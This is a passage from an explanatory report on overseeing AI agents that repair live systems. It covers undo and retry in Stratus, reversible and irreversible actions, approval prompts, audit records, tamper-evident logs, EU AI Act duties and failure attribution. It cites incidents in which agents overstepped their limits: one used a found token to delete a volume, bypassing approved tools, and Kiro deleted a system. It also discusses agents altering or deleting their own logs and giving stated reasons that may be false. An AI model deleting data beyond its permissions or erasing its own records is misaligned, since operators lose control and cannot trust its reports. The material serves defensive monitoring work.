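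The proof also assumes that the system doesn't change while an agent only reads from it, but a live system can get worse on its own during that time, for example because traffic rises. Such changes can also mislead Stratus when it decides whether to commit a repair, because it compares severity before and after the repair, not with and without it. Stratus would undo a good repair if a traffic surge just afterwards raised severity, and it would keep a useless or harmful one if severity fell because a brief overload ended by itself.

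Severity also covers only what the alerts and other measures detect. Deleting last year's bookings might trigger no alert, so the rule would let the agent commit the deletion. To prevent this, Stratus rejects any action it can't undo or replaces it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

When the agent changes a Kubernetes object, Stratus saves the object's previous state on a stack so that it can undo the latest change first. In one example, the agent deletes a pod and then changes the settings of a service named `geo` twice. Stratus reverses the second change to `geo`, then the first, and then restores the pod. If it restored the states in the opposite order, `geo` would end up with the settings it had after the first change.

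Stratus also rejects shell programs that combine several commands, because the researchers consider it unrealistic to verify every possible combination. It blocks interactive commands too, such as those that open a text editor and wait for input. With GPT-4o, 10.5% of the agent's commands would otherwise have hung.

### Tests with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested Stratus with GPT-4o on the repair problems in AIOpsLab and ITBench. They compared the full system with a version that kept trying from wherever its last attempt had ended, and with a version that had only one attempt:

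| Version of Stratus | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | Average time | ITBench, 18 problems | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 69.2% | 812 seconds | 50.0% | 1,721 seconds |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% | 1,222 seconds | 50.0% | 1,712 seconds |
| One attempt | 15.4% | 73 seconds | 11.1% | 267 seconds |

In AIOpsLab, the agent solved two problems with one attempt, three when it could retry, and nine when it could also undo its actions. The researchers explain that failed repairs usually leave the system harder to fix. More than 80% of the problems needed at least one retry, and more than 30% needed at least five.

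Undo made no difference to the success rate in ITBench. The agent could clear the alerts in eight of the problems just by restarting pods, a weakness that Clark and colleagues later criticized. It also noticed and corrected many of its mistakes without undo, such as naming a program image that didn't exist. The researchers point out that ITBench's checks could miss harmful changes left by earlier attempts.

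The AIOpsLab result is good evidence that undo can help, but 13 problems are too few to say by how much. The score also depended on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Across five temperatures, the full system solved between 33.3% and 69.2% of the problems, and the published comparison uses the best setting. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a stronger one may need fewer retries. However, Clark and colleagues still credited undo for Stratus's slight lead in repairs without noise on SREGym.

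A very tight limit on an agent's steps can make it useless. The researchers tested different limits on all of AIOpsLab's tasks, including those that only involve diagnosis. Stratus solved none of the tasks with 3 steps and 53.5% with 10, and allowing more than 15 brought little further gain.

### What can and can't be undone

The hardest assumption to meet is that undoing an action restores the checkpoint exactly. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which develops a theory of agents whose instructions change midway, divides actions that change the world into three classes. A reversible action has an inverse that restores the earlier state exactly. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can bring about an acceptable state. An irreversible action has no compensation, or none worth carrying out. *POLAR* (2026) traces the use of compensation in agents to sagas, a database technique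 from 1987 in which each step of a long transaction has a compensating step.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a previous state exactly: someone recorded that state in full, the agent already has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Some common actions are harder to undo than they look because they don't meet all three conditions.

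Restarting a service fails the first condition, because nobody has recorded what was in its memory. The loss hardly matters if the memory held only requests that customers' browsers will send again. If it held unsaved orders, there may be nothing to restore them from.

Whether a customer can recover a deleted volume depends on the company that hosts it. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs, so customers can reverse those deletions for two days. After that, the customer needs a backup from before the deletion and has to re-enter any data newer than the backup. Engineers can therefore make an action reversible by changing the tool, as Stratus does with deleted files.

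A sent message can't be undone once somebody has read it. Suppose an agent wrongly tells 10,000 of the ticket agency's customers by email that a concert has been cancelled. The agency can delete its own copy and send a correction, but some customers will already have cancelled their hotels. The agency could compensate them, at a cost nobody knew when the agent sent the email.

A change to a database's schema, meaning its structure, may be reversible at first and become harder to reverse as new data arrives. Suppose an agent splits the column for customers' names into two columns, and the booking service becomes slow (the figures are invented):

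```
14:10   copy of the bookings table saved         52,300 bookings
14:12   agent splits the column
14:40   customers have added 410 bookings        52,710 bookings
14:41   agent restores the copy                  52,300 bookings
```

The agent deletes 410 new bookings when it restores the checkpoint exactly. It could have kept them by rejoining the two columns instead. But if the agent had removed a column, such as one recording wheelchair access, the saved copy could supply that information only for the old bookings, and staff would have to ask the 410 new customers.

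Waghmare and Sufi observed the same problem in small experiments. When an agent restored a saved copy of a file, it erased the edits a colleague had made since. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's work if the edits were in different paragraphs, and otherwise left the conflict unresolved. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row somebody else had added to it. Under Stratus's definition, this would count as a perfect undo because the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

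An undo on a live system should reverse the agent's own changes and leave everyone else's alone. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes labelling every write with the task that caused it, so that a program can later reverse only that task's writes. This is difficult because a single task may change files, a database and an outside web service, which differ in how they support earlier versions, if they support them at all.

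Rolling back a software release can cause a similar problem. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that if engineers have released dozens of changes since the last good version, returning to it may also remove security patches and fixes for other bugs. They recommend switches that turn off one feature at a time and leave the other changes in place.

### What an approver has to see

If an action can't be undone, a company can require a person to approve it first. This helps only if the approver can tell a good request from a bad one, and an approval prompt that shows only the next command may leave out the information they need.

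*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer judged 12 office tasks, half of which would break a rule the user had set. In one task, the user allowed an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent then asked to send the auditor `report.csv`. The request looked harmless unless the reviewer knew the agent had copied raw invoices into the file.

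| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact action, user's rule and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

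People clearly approved fewer harmful requests when the prompt gave more information. Whether organizing that information around the consequence helps is less certain, because the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance after statistical adjustment. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests.

Engineers dealing with an outage might know the system much better than the volunteers did, but they would be under more pressure. Harmful requests should also be far rarer in practice than one in two, so an approver probably pays less attention to each request.

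Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the user's original restriction, the exact action, its combined effect and the evidence for that effect, including anything missing. For the drained cell, a request on these lines might look like this:

```
rule      "No drains after 14:45. Stadium tickets go on sale at 15:00."
action    drain cell B of booking-service (now 14:20)
reason    14% of requests to cell B fail; 0.2% in the other cells
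effect    load on the other three cells rises from 60% to 80%
undo      put cell B back on the list, about 2 minutes
unknown   whether the other cells can handle the 15:00 sale without cell B
```

The last line gives the engineer something useful to decide. Trusted software should fill in the action and its effect, because an agent that misunderstands the situation may also misdescribe its plan. Actus already has the dry run and capacity figures, so it could supply most of these lines.

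### Approval out of habit

People also stop reading approval prompts if they see too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file damage by agents and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval for all actions to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains.

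Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise said they gave up reviewing permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions that appeared in prompts, depending on how the permission settings worked, so an approval button alone is weak protection.

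In the one test available, asking for approval only when an action can't be reversed did not reduce the number of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to 1,209 recorded agent runs that involved no attack. A rule based on reversibility, with an added check on sending data to outsiders, would have produced 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule that separated reading from writing. The recordings come from general tests of agents, and repairs to a live system may include more reversible changes, such as adding copies of a service.

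A company can also require one approval for a whole plan instead of one for each command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds this approach in some existing systems. With it, an agent like Stratus, which can run up to 20 commands in one transaction, would need one approval instead of as many as 20. The approver would need to see the effect of the whole plan, and the agent would need a new approval if it changed any part of the plan.

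### Whether checks slow down recovery

Checks can prolong an outage. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas write that Google's engineers typically aim to acknowledge an alert within five minutes. At the ticket agency, 187 payments were failing every minute at 14:08. At that rate, waiting five minutes for an engineer would add about 935 failed payments, even if the agent's plan was right.

Google's arrangement seems to make this worse, since its agent can act without approval in minor incidents but has to wait for an engineer before critical operations, where a delay may cost the most. But a wrong action in those cases can also cost the most. Approval is worth the wait if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the delay:

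```
p x c x H  >  D

p = probability that the proposed action is harmful
c = share of harmful actions that the approver stops
H = cost of a harmful action
D = cost of the delay
```

Suppose, using invented costs, that waiting five minutes for approval costs $5,000 and the approver stops 75% of harmful actions, roughly as volunteers did with the best prompt. If a harmful action would destroy data worth $1.5 million, approval is worth the delay when more than about 1 in 225 proposed actions is harmful. If the harm is reversible and would cost only $20,000, more than 1 in 3 must be harmful. The ticket agency should therefore let its agent restart a service or drain a cell without approval once the automatic checks have passed, but require approval before it deletes data.

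The wait for approval may also be short in a major outage, because engineers are usually already working on it. The agent can have the plan and the dry run ready when they need to decide. The control layer should repeat its checks after approval, since traffic may have changed while the engineer was reading.

Automatic checks probably take seconds rather than minutes, although Google hasn't published how long Actus needs. The delay could be much longer if the outage also disables the control layer or the monitoring data it relies on. In a post on Google's cloud blog introducing the white paper, Malesevic and Heiser (2026) list automated or manual backup options among the requirements for Google's agents. The ticket agency's engineers therefore need a way to drain a cell themselves when the control layer is down, and need to practise using it before an outage.

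## Recording what an agent did

Dry runs and approval requests help an engineer judge an action before it runs. Other people may have to understand the same action afterwards. Suppose an agent repairs the online shop one afternoon by restoring CART_ADDR. The next morning, an engineer sees that the frontend's settings have changed and wants to know what happened. The agent record has to answer four questions:

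| Question | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | the tool or command, its parameters, its target and the time |
| On whose authority? | the agent's identity and version, the account it used, the person who gave it the task, and the approver or the rule that made approval unnecessary |
| On what evidence? | the agent's instructions, its queries, the results it received and its stated reasons |
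| With what effect? | the tool's result, the settings before and after, and later measurements of the service's health |

Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google write that agents must log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons for choosing an action and how confident they were. But a stated reason is text that the model wrote, and it may not be what led to the action. If the record also includes the query results, an engineer can at least check whether those results support the stated reason.

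### What a server log leaves out

Kubernetes can keep an audit log of the requests its API server receives. If an engineer named Maria starts the agent under her own account, the entry for the repair might look like this (simplified, with invented details):

```
time      14:21:08
user      maria
verb      patch
object    deployment "frontend", namespace "shop"
client    kubectl
```

The entry would be the same if Maria had typed the command herself or if a thief had used her key, so it doesn't change the odds between these explanations. The dispute over the AWS outage in December 2025 shows why this matters. If Kiro, the agent, was using an engineer's role, a log that named only the role couldn't show whether Kiro or the engineer had chosen to delete the system.

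The record has to name the agent, the run and the person who assigned the task. Giving the agent its own account solves only part of the problem, because an entry that names only the agent doesn't show that the task came from Maria or which of two runs on the same day took the action. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require Google to attribute each autonomous action to a unique agent identity and to keep "a complete, immutable record" from which authorized people can reconstruct what the agent did.

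Even with the right names, the audit log covers only requests to Kubernetes. It doesn't show which traces the agent read before it acted, or whether shoppers could use their carts afterwards.

### A run as a tree of spans

Engineers can record an agent's run with the same tracing tools they use for customers' requests. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues from BMW and Amazon Web Services do this to test agents in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026). They record each model call, tool call or use of memory as a span with a name, an identifier, start and end times, and details of the step. Each trace covers one turn, from a user's input to the agent's reply.

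Each span also stores the identifier of its parent, the step that started it, so a program can assemble the spans into a tree. Here is an invented run that follows Codex's successful repair of the shop, with a sub-agent added:

```
invoke_agent shop-repair                       34.0 s
  chat gpt-5.4                                  5.1 s
  tools/call search_traces       (client)       1.2 s
    tools/call search_traces     (server)       1.1 s
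  chat gpt-5.4                                  6.8 s
  invoke_agent settings-reader                  8.5 s
    chat gpt-5.4                                4.0 s
    execute_tool read_settings                  0.6 s
    chat gpt-5.4                                3.9 s
  chat gpt-5.4                                  7.3 s
  tools/call restore_variable    (client)       0.7 s
    tools/call restore_variable  (server)       0.6 s
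  chat gpt-5.4                                  4.4 s
```

An `invoke_agent` span covers everything one agent does in the run, including the work of any sub-agent it starts. A `chat` span covers one call to the model. Tool calls appear as `execute_tool`, or as `tools/call` if they go through the Model Context Protocol.

The client and server spans come from different programs, often on different machines. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) describes a common fault in such systems: the agent produces one trace, the server produces another, and nothing connects them. An accepted proposal from Model Context Protocol documents how to join the two:

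1. The agent's program creates a random identifier for the trace when the run begins.
2. When it calls a tool, it adds a `traceparent` field to the message. The field contains the trace's identifier and that of the client's span.
3. The server creates its own span with the same trace identifier and records the client's span as the parent.
4. Both programs send their spans to the monitoring system, which assembles the tree.

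The field looks like this:

```
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-9c1e5f0a7d3b4286a1f4c0e79b2d6835-51d7e2a90c4f8b36-01"
}
```

The longest number identifies the trace, and the next one identifies the span. If the server passes the field on to a database that supports tracing, the database's work appears in the same tree.

Customers' requests, however, have separate traces. When the agent reads the trace of a failed cart request, that trace keeps its own identifier, so the agent's record has to list it as evidence. Requests that succeed after the repair are also outside the agent's tree, so somebody has to add their results to the record to show the repair's effect.

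### OpenTelemetry's field names

OpenTelemetry publishes conventions for naming these spans and the details they hold, so that different monitoring products can read them. The main fields for an agent that repairs systems are these:

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | the kind of step, such as `chat` or `execute_tool` |
| `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | the agent |
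| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | the session that the step belongs to |
| `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | the model that the program requested and the one that answered |
| `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | the tool and the individual call |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | what the agent sent to the tool and what it got back |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | the agent's instructions, the conversation sent to the model, and the model's replies |
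| `mcp.method.name`, `mcp.session.id` | the protocol request and the session with the server |

The model that answers a request can differ from the one requested, because a provider may use a particular dated version when the request gives only a general model name. An engineer who wants to know whether a new version caused a mistake needs the name of the version that answered.

The fields for arguments, results, instructions and messages are optional. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* warns that they may contain sensitive information and recommends leaving out instructions and messages by default. A company that accepts the defaults will therefore have a record of which tools its agent called, but not of the arguments it passed to them.

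The conventions are also unfinished. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository, and its old list of fields, *Gen AI*, now marks them as moved. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they still have "Development" status and that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. Several names have already changed. For example, `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says that programs that used the old conventions should keep emitting them until users opt in to the new ones. Two agents at one company may therefore use different names for the same thing.

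Researchers also choose their own field names. Kohl and colleagues group an agent's traces by a field called `ai.conversation.id`, so a search for `gen_ai.conversation.id` would find none of them. A company that keeps records for years should store the version of the conventions with each record.

The `gen_ai` fields also describe what an agent did better than they describe who authorized it or what effect it had. The list has no field for the person who approved an action, the incident it concerned, or the service's health afterwards, so companies have to add these themselves.

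### A record of the CART_ADDR repair

Here is what a complete record of the repair could contain, brought together from several spans. The `gen_ai` names come from OpenTelemetry, and the `shop` names and all the values are invented:

```
WHAT THE AGENT DID
gen_ai.operation.name        execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name             restore_variable
gen_ai.tool.call.arguments   {"service": "frontend", "name": "CART_ADDR"}
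time                         14:21:08

ON WHOSE AUTHORITY
gen_ai.agent.name            shop-repair
gen_ai.agent.version         2026-09-30
gen_ai.conversation.id       run-0412
shop.account                 system:serviceaccount:shop:agent
shop.requested_by            maria
shop.incident                412
shop.approval                not required (rule 7, restore_variable)

In this example, the record includes the evidence for the agent's action and the reason the agent gave. The `shop.evidence` field lists a trace of a failed cart request and revision 41 of the frontend settings, with a saved copy of each. The `shop.stated_reason` field reads, "Cart requests fail but all pods are healthy. CART_ADDR is missing from the frontend."

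WITH WHAT EFFECT
gen_ai.tool.call.result      {"before": null, "after": "cart:8080"}
shop.failed_cart_requests    14:20: 212 per minute    14:25: 0 per minute
```

The agent can supply the stated reason, but other programs should fill in most of the rest. The service behind `restore_variable` has the account name and the old and new values. A monitoring program has to add the last line, because the agent finishes its run several minutes before 14:25.

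### How the action interface affects the record

The tool's name tells an engineer much more if the agent has a restricted action set. Here is the same repair through three interfaces:

```
open shell       name        execute_tool bash
                 arguments   OLD=$(git show HEAD~1:frontend.env | grep CART_ADDR)
                             kubectl set env deployment/frontend "$OLD"

wide tool        name        execute_tool kubectl
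                 arguments   set env deployment/frontend CART_ADDR=cart:8080

restricted set   name        execute_tool restore_variable
                 arguments   service=frontend, name=CART_ADDR
```

If the company records tool names without their arguments, a `bash` or `kubectl` entry could be a harmless query or the deletion of the shop. A `restore_variable` entry still shows the kind of change, but not which variable the agent restored.

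If the log includes arguments, the wide tool's entry is about as clear as the restricted action's. The shell script is harder to interpret because it doesn't contain the address it applied. To find that address, an engineer has to know what `git` returned at the time. If the agent saves a script to a file and then runs `bash repair.sh`, the record is even less informative unless the company also kept the file.

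Typed actions are also easier to count. A company can find out how often its agent restarted the payment service last month by searching for one action and one parameter. If the agent used a shell, the company would have to recognize every command that restarts a service, including those inside scripts. Clark and colleagues faced a similar problem when they had to classify `kubectl exec` as either reading or writing.

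The agent can still restore the wrong variable, but engineers can notice the mistake sooner when the record is clear. The break-even calculation for shell access left out this advantage of restricted actions.

### Where to record

A company can record an agent's actions in the agent's own program, at the tools it calls, or in the operating system of the machine it runs on:

| Place | What it captures | What it misses |
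|---|---|---|
| Agent's program | prompts, model replies, stated reasons, tool calls and results | what a script does once it has started |
| Tool or gateway | the account, parameters and result of every request that passes through | the agent's reasons, and requests that take another route |
| Operating system | programs started, files changed, network connections | the purpose of an action, and its effects on other machines |

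Recording in the agent's program is usually easiest, because the program already handles every prompt and tool call. Monitoring products can then display the run as a sequence of steps. Honeycomb, for example, asks developers to put a conversation identifier, an agent name and an operation on every agent span. But the recording code runs only inside that program. If the agent starts a script, the script has no recording code unless somebody added it.

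A gateway is a program that stands between an agent and its tools. Google's Actus is the gateway for changes to production and records each one, while AI Operator keeps its own record of its investigation. But a gateway can't record a request that bypasses it. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent found a token in a file and sent its request directly to Railway. A gateway for the agent's approved tools would not have recorded that request, though Railway could have recorded the deletion.

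Recording in the operating system captures much of what a script does. One way to do this on Linux is eBPF, which lets an administrator run small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, when chosen events occur. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a tool that uses eBPF to watch agents without changing their code. According to its documentation (eunomia-bpf, *agentsight 0.2.25*), the tool records shell commands with their arguments and exit status, the files they write or delete, and the network destinations they contact.

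In the shell repair, the script shows `$OLD` instead of the real address. The shell fills in the address before it starts kubectl, so the operating system can record `CART_ADDR=cart:8080`. But the operating system can't record the change itself, because Kubernetes makes it on another machine.

Low-level events also reveal little about an agent's purpose. An agent may delete a file as part of a normal clean-up or at the start of an attack. The *AgentSight* paper argues that existing tools capture either what an agent intends or what it does to the system, and can't match the two. AgentSight therefore also traces the agent's encrypted traffic to record its prompts and the model's replies. This gives it some of the information available to the agent's program, even if the agent is a commercial product whose code the company can't change.

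If a company can record changes to a live system in only one place, the tool or gateway seems best, because every approved change passes through it with a known account and definite parameters. The agent's program can then add the evidence and reasons for each change, linked by the trace identifier. Recording in the operating system adds most when the agent has a shell, and very little when the agent can only call ten typed actions on a remote server.

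### Records that the agent can alter

eunomia-dev's *AgentSight*, the project's own page, warns that somebody can tamper with records made inside an agent's program. The project is promoting an alternative, but the warning is sound. If an agent can edit its own log files or switch off recording, a log without any deletions is weak evidence that it deleted nothing.

Bayes' rule shows how weak. Suppose that an honest log always shows a deletion, so a clean log rules one out completely. If there is instead a 20% chance that the agent's log would look clean after a deletion, a clean log divides the odds of a deletion only by 5. (The figures are invented.)

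An agent can destroy the record of its own actions without intending to deceive anyone. In the Australian Signals Directorate's example, somebody asked an agent to clean up firewall logs, and it did. An agent told to free disk space might likewise delete its own record to complete the task. PocketOS lost its backups because they were on a volume that an agent deleted, and a log on that volume would have been lost too.

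The simplest protection is to send each entry immediately to storage where the agent's credentials can't change or delete anything. Companies can also make later changes detectable with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint covers the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

```
fingerprint(n)  =  H( fingerprint(n-1), entry(n) )
```

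If somebody changes an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the fingerprints of the entries after it. Somebody who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the company has to keep a copy of the latest one elsewhere. It should update that copy often, because somebody could remove entries added since the last copy without causing a mismatch.

These methods protect an entry only after the program has written it. They can't reveal an action that nobody recorded or correct a false reason the agent supplied. An independent record kept at the tool helps find actions missing from the agent's record, because any change that appears only in the tool's record needs an explanation.

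### Volume, secrets and personal data

Complete records can be large because an agent sends the whole conversation to the model with every call. Suppose that a run has 50 model calls and each adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation (invented figures). Saving the full input each time uses far more space than saving each new part once:

```
full input each time    2,000 x (1 + 2 + ... + 50)   =  2,550,000 tokens
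each part once          2,000 x 50                   =    100,000 tokens
```

At about four bytes per token, the larger record is around 10 MB. The ticket agency's 1,000 incidents a year would need about 10 GB, which is cheap to store. Volume is a bigger problem for a chatbot with millions of conversations than for an agent that repairs a few systems, so it is a poor reason to leave out the evidence for a repair.

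Sampling could do more damage. If the agency keeps one trace in a hundred and samples its agent's runs at the same rate, it will lose the records of about 99% of repairs. It should keep the record of every run that changes something.

Secrets are harder to keep out of the record. When an agent reads a service's settings, the result may include a database password, which then ends up in the record. With a typed tool, programmers can mark a parameter as secret so the recorder always leaves it out. With a shell, the recorder has to search free text for anything that looks like a password, and it will probably miss some.

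OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle instructions, messages and replies:

- Leave them out, which is the default.
- Save them on the spans. This suits test environments, or production systems where the volume is manageable and the storage meets privacy rules.
- Save them in separate storage and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with a lot of data or sensitive content.

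With separate storage, a company can let many engineers see which tools an agent called but only a few see the contents. OpenTelemetry also lets a company's own code change the contents before storage, for example to remove customers' names. The conventions recommend running this code even when sampling drops the span.

Separate storage also makes it easier to delete personal data. If an agent reads a log containing a customer's email address and the company copies the whole result into permanent storage, it may later be unable to meet a valid request to delete the address. The company can instead keep the basic facts of the action permanently and the query results for a shorter time.

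Evidence can also be deleted too early. If the agent record only points to a trace that the monitoring system deletes after two weeks, an engineer who investigates a month later will find the agent's reason but not the evidence for it. The shop's record therefore includes copies of the evidence. The company needs to copy only the few results the agent relied on, not everything it read.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

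The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 puts a similar duty on deployers, the organizations that use the system.

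If the ticket agency bought a high-risk agent, the vendor would be the provider and the agency would be the deployer. Each would have to retain the logs it controls. The Act has no general list of fields that logs must contain, so a log might satisfy Article 12 without including an agent's stated reasons.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts.

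Most agents that repair software will probably not be high-risk under the Act. Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or people's health, safety and property. Its examples include systems for monitoring water pressure and controlling fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

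An agent that restarts the ticket agency's payment service does nothing of this kind. An agent that manages fire alarms in a data centre might well be high-risk. An agent that repairs a cloud provider's software is a less clear case, because it has no direct safety function but an outage could affect hospitals or power companies.

An agent also doesn't become high-risk just because it repairs a high-risk system. Recruitment software can be high-risk, for example, while the agent that restarts its servers is not. But if the agent changes how the software ranks applicants, the software's provider may need the record of what the agent did to tell whether the change was a substantial modification.

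A company can also take on a provider's duties by changing an agent's purpose. If an electricity company buys a general repair agent and makes it a safety component of the grid, the company becomes the provider under Article 25. The company would then have to ensure that the agent can produce the logs Article 12 requires, even if the original vendor never designed it to.

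## Finding out from the record why an agent failed

A complete record lists every step of a failed run, but someone still has to work out which step caused the failure. Researchers call this failure attribution. Engineers also need to know whether the fault lay in the model, a tool, the data or the permissions, because each needs a different fix. For example, new instructions for the agent won't help if a tool returned the wrong number.

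### The first error message and the decisive mistake

Suppose that the ticket agency's database fills its disk at 14:06 and payments start to fail. The agency's agent is allowed to restart the payment service and to add disk space to the database. It leaves this record (invented):

```
step  time   action or statement                         result
1     14:09  search_traces(payment-service, 24 hours)    error: timed out
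2     14:09  search_traces(payment-service, 5 minutes)   no answer from database
3     14:10  read_metric(database, disk_usage)           71%, measured 14:00
4     14:10  "The disk has room, so the connection
             must have dropped."
5     14:11  restart(payment-service)                    restarted
6     14:13  read_metric(payment-service, failures)      190 per minute
7     14:14  restart(database)                           error: permission denied
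8     14:14  "I need more permissions to repair this."   run ends
```

The run went wrong at step 4, where the agent mistook a ten-minute-old reading for the current one. The first visible error, the timeout in step 1, did no harm because the agent repeated the search over a shorter period. The last visible error is the refusal in step 7. An engineer who reads only the closing message might respond by letting the agent restart databases, but a restart would not have freed disk space.

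Step 4 produced no error message. Software can report a refused request or a search that takes too long, but it can't detect a wrong conclusion drawn from a valid reading. Error messages therefore tend to come from harmless mishaps or late consequences of the real mistake, much as alerts on a live system tend to come from the frontend.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

To claim that step 4 caused the failure is to claim that the run would have succeeded if step 4 had been different. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turn this into a definition. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake at step t is decisive if:

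```
Z(run) = 1     and     Z(run with step t corrected) = 0
```

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

Engineers can test such a claim with a replay. They restore the system to its state just before the step, substitute a different action or result, and let the agent continue. Suppose that the agency does this on a copy of its system, and that `read_metric` reuses old answers for up to 15 minutes unless the agent asks for a fresh one:

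| Change | Result of the replay |
|---|---|
| Step 1: the search succeeds | still fails |
| Step 3: the tool returns the current reading, 100% | agent adds disk space, payments recover |
| Step 4: the agent notices the time and asks for a fresh reading | agent adds disk space, payments recover |
| Step 7: the agent may restart the database | disk still full, still fails |

The replays rule out steps 1 and 7 as the cause of the failure. They don't show whether the tool or the model was at fault, because correcting either would have saved the run. The tool is at fault if its description says it returns the current value, but if the description says it returns the latest stored value with its time, the model should have checked the time. The agency would be wise to change both the tool and the model.

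One replay is weak evidence, because a model's output varies from run to run. Suppose that the agency continues the run from step 4 twenty times without any correction, and the agent stumbles on the full disk in 4 of them. With the correction, it repairs the database in 17 out of 20:

```
effect of step 4  =  17/20 - 4/20  =  0.65
```

If the engineers had run the corrected version only once, they couldn't have told whether the correction or luck was responsible.

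To run a replay, the agency would also need a copy of its system as it was at 14:10, which few companies keep. Most research therefore relies on people or models to read the record and judge what a replay would have shown.

### Sorting failures by cause

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, read 170 failed runs in this way. In each, they marked the first failure from which the agent did not recover and gave it one of nine causes. Of these runs, 42 came from Flash, a Microsoft agent that follows troubleshooting guides to diagnose recurring incidents in production cloud services. Its failures divide as follows:

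| Where the fault lay | Cause | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | misread a tool's output | 14 |
| Model | did not follow its instructions or plan | 10 |
| Model | invented or dropped information | 4 |
| Request | lacked information the agent needed | 8 |
| Tool or connection | system failure, such as an unreachable service | 6 |
| Permissions | blocked by a safety policy or access restriction | 0 |

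The model caused two thirds of the failures, and the most common was the same kind of mistake as the one in step 4. The table covers only runs with at least one failure by the agent, so it may understate the other causes. Permissions can matter a lot in other systems. Policies and access restrictions accounted for 9 of 44 failures in runs by Magentic-One, a general-purpose agent system that browses the web and handles files.

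People can apply these categories consistently. When three annotators labelled the same 30 runs, their average agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But labelling is slow, taking 22 minutes on average for a Flash run and 62.5 hours for all 170 runs.

Researchers disagree on what counts as the decisive step. Barke and colleagues describe a run in which Zhang and colleagues had marked a mistake that the agent then recovered from by switching tools. The run became hopeless only later, when the agent invented a file path. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which draws on about 1,400 long runs, argues instead for looking for the first mistake, because a long run typically goes off course at a single step and that error affects every later step. Which view is right probably depends on how often an agent notices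 its own mistakes. Of the Magentic-One runs, 68% contained at least two failures, so the first was not always the one that mattered.

### How well models found the mistake in 2025

Zhang and colleagues built the first large test of automated attribution, a dataset called Who&When. It has 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together on questions that require web searches, files or calculation. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They read the logs without replaying the runs, and each was at first unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

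The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the mistake in three ways. It could read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose the half of the log that seemed to contain it. Reading the whole log identified the right agent most often, in 53.5% of cases. Going step by step identified the right step most often, but in only 14.2% of cases.

On runs of at most 10 steps, GPT-4o found the right step about 13% of the time when it read the whole log, which is worse than the 19% expected from random guessing. All three methods scored close to zero on runs of 93 to 130 steps.

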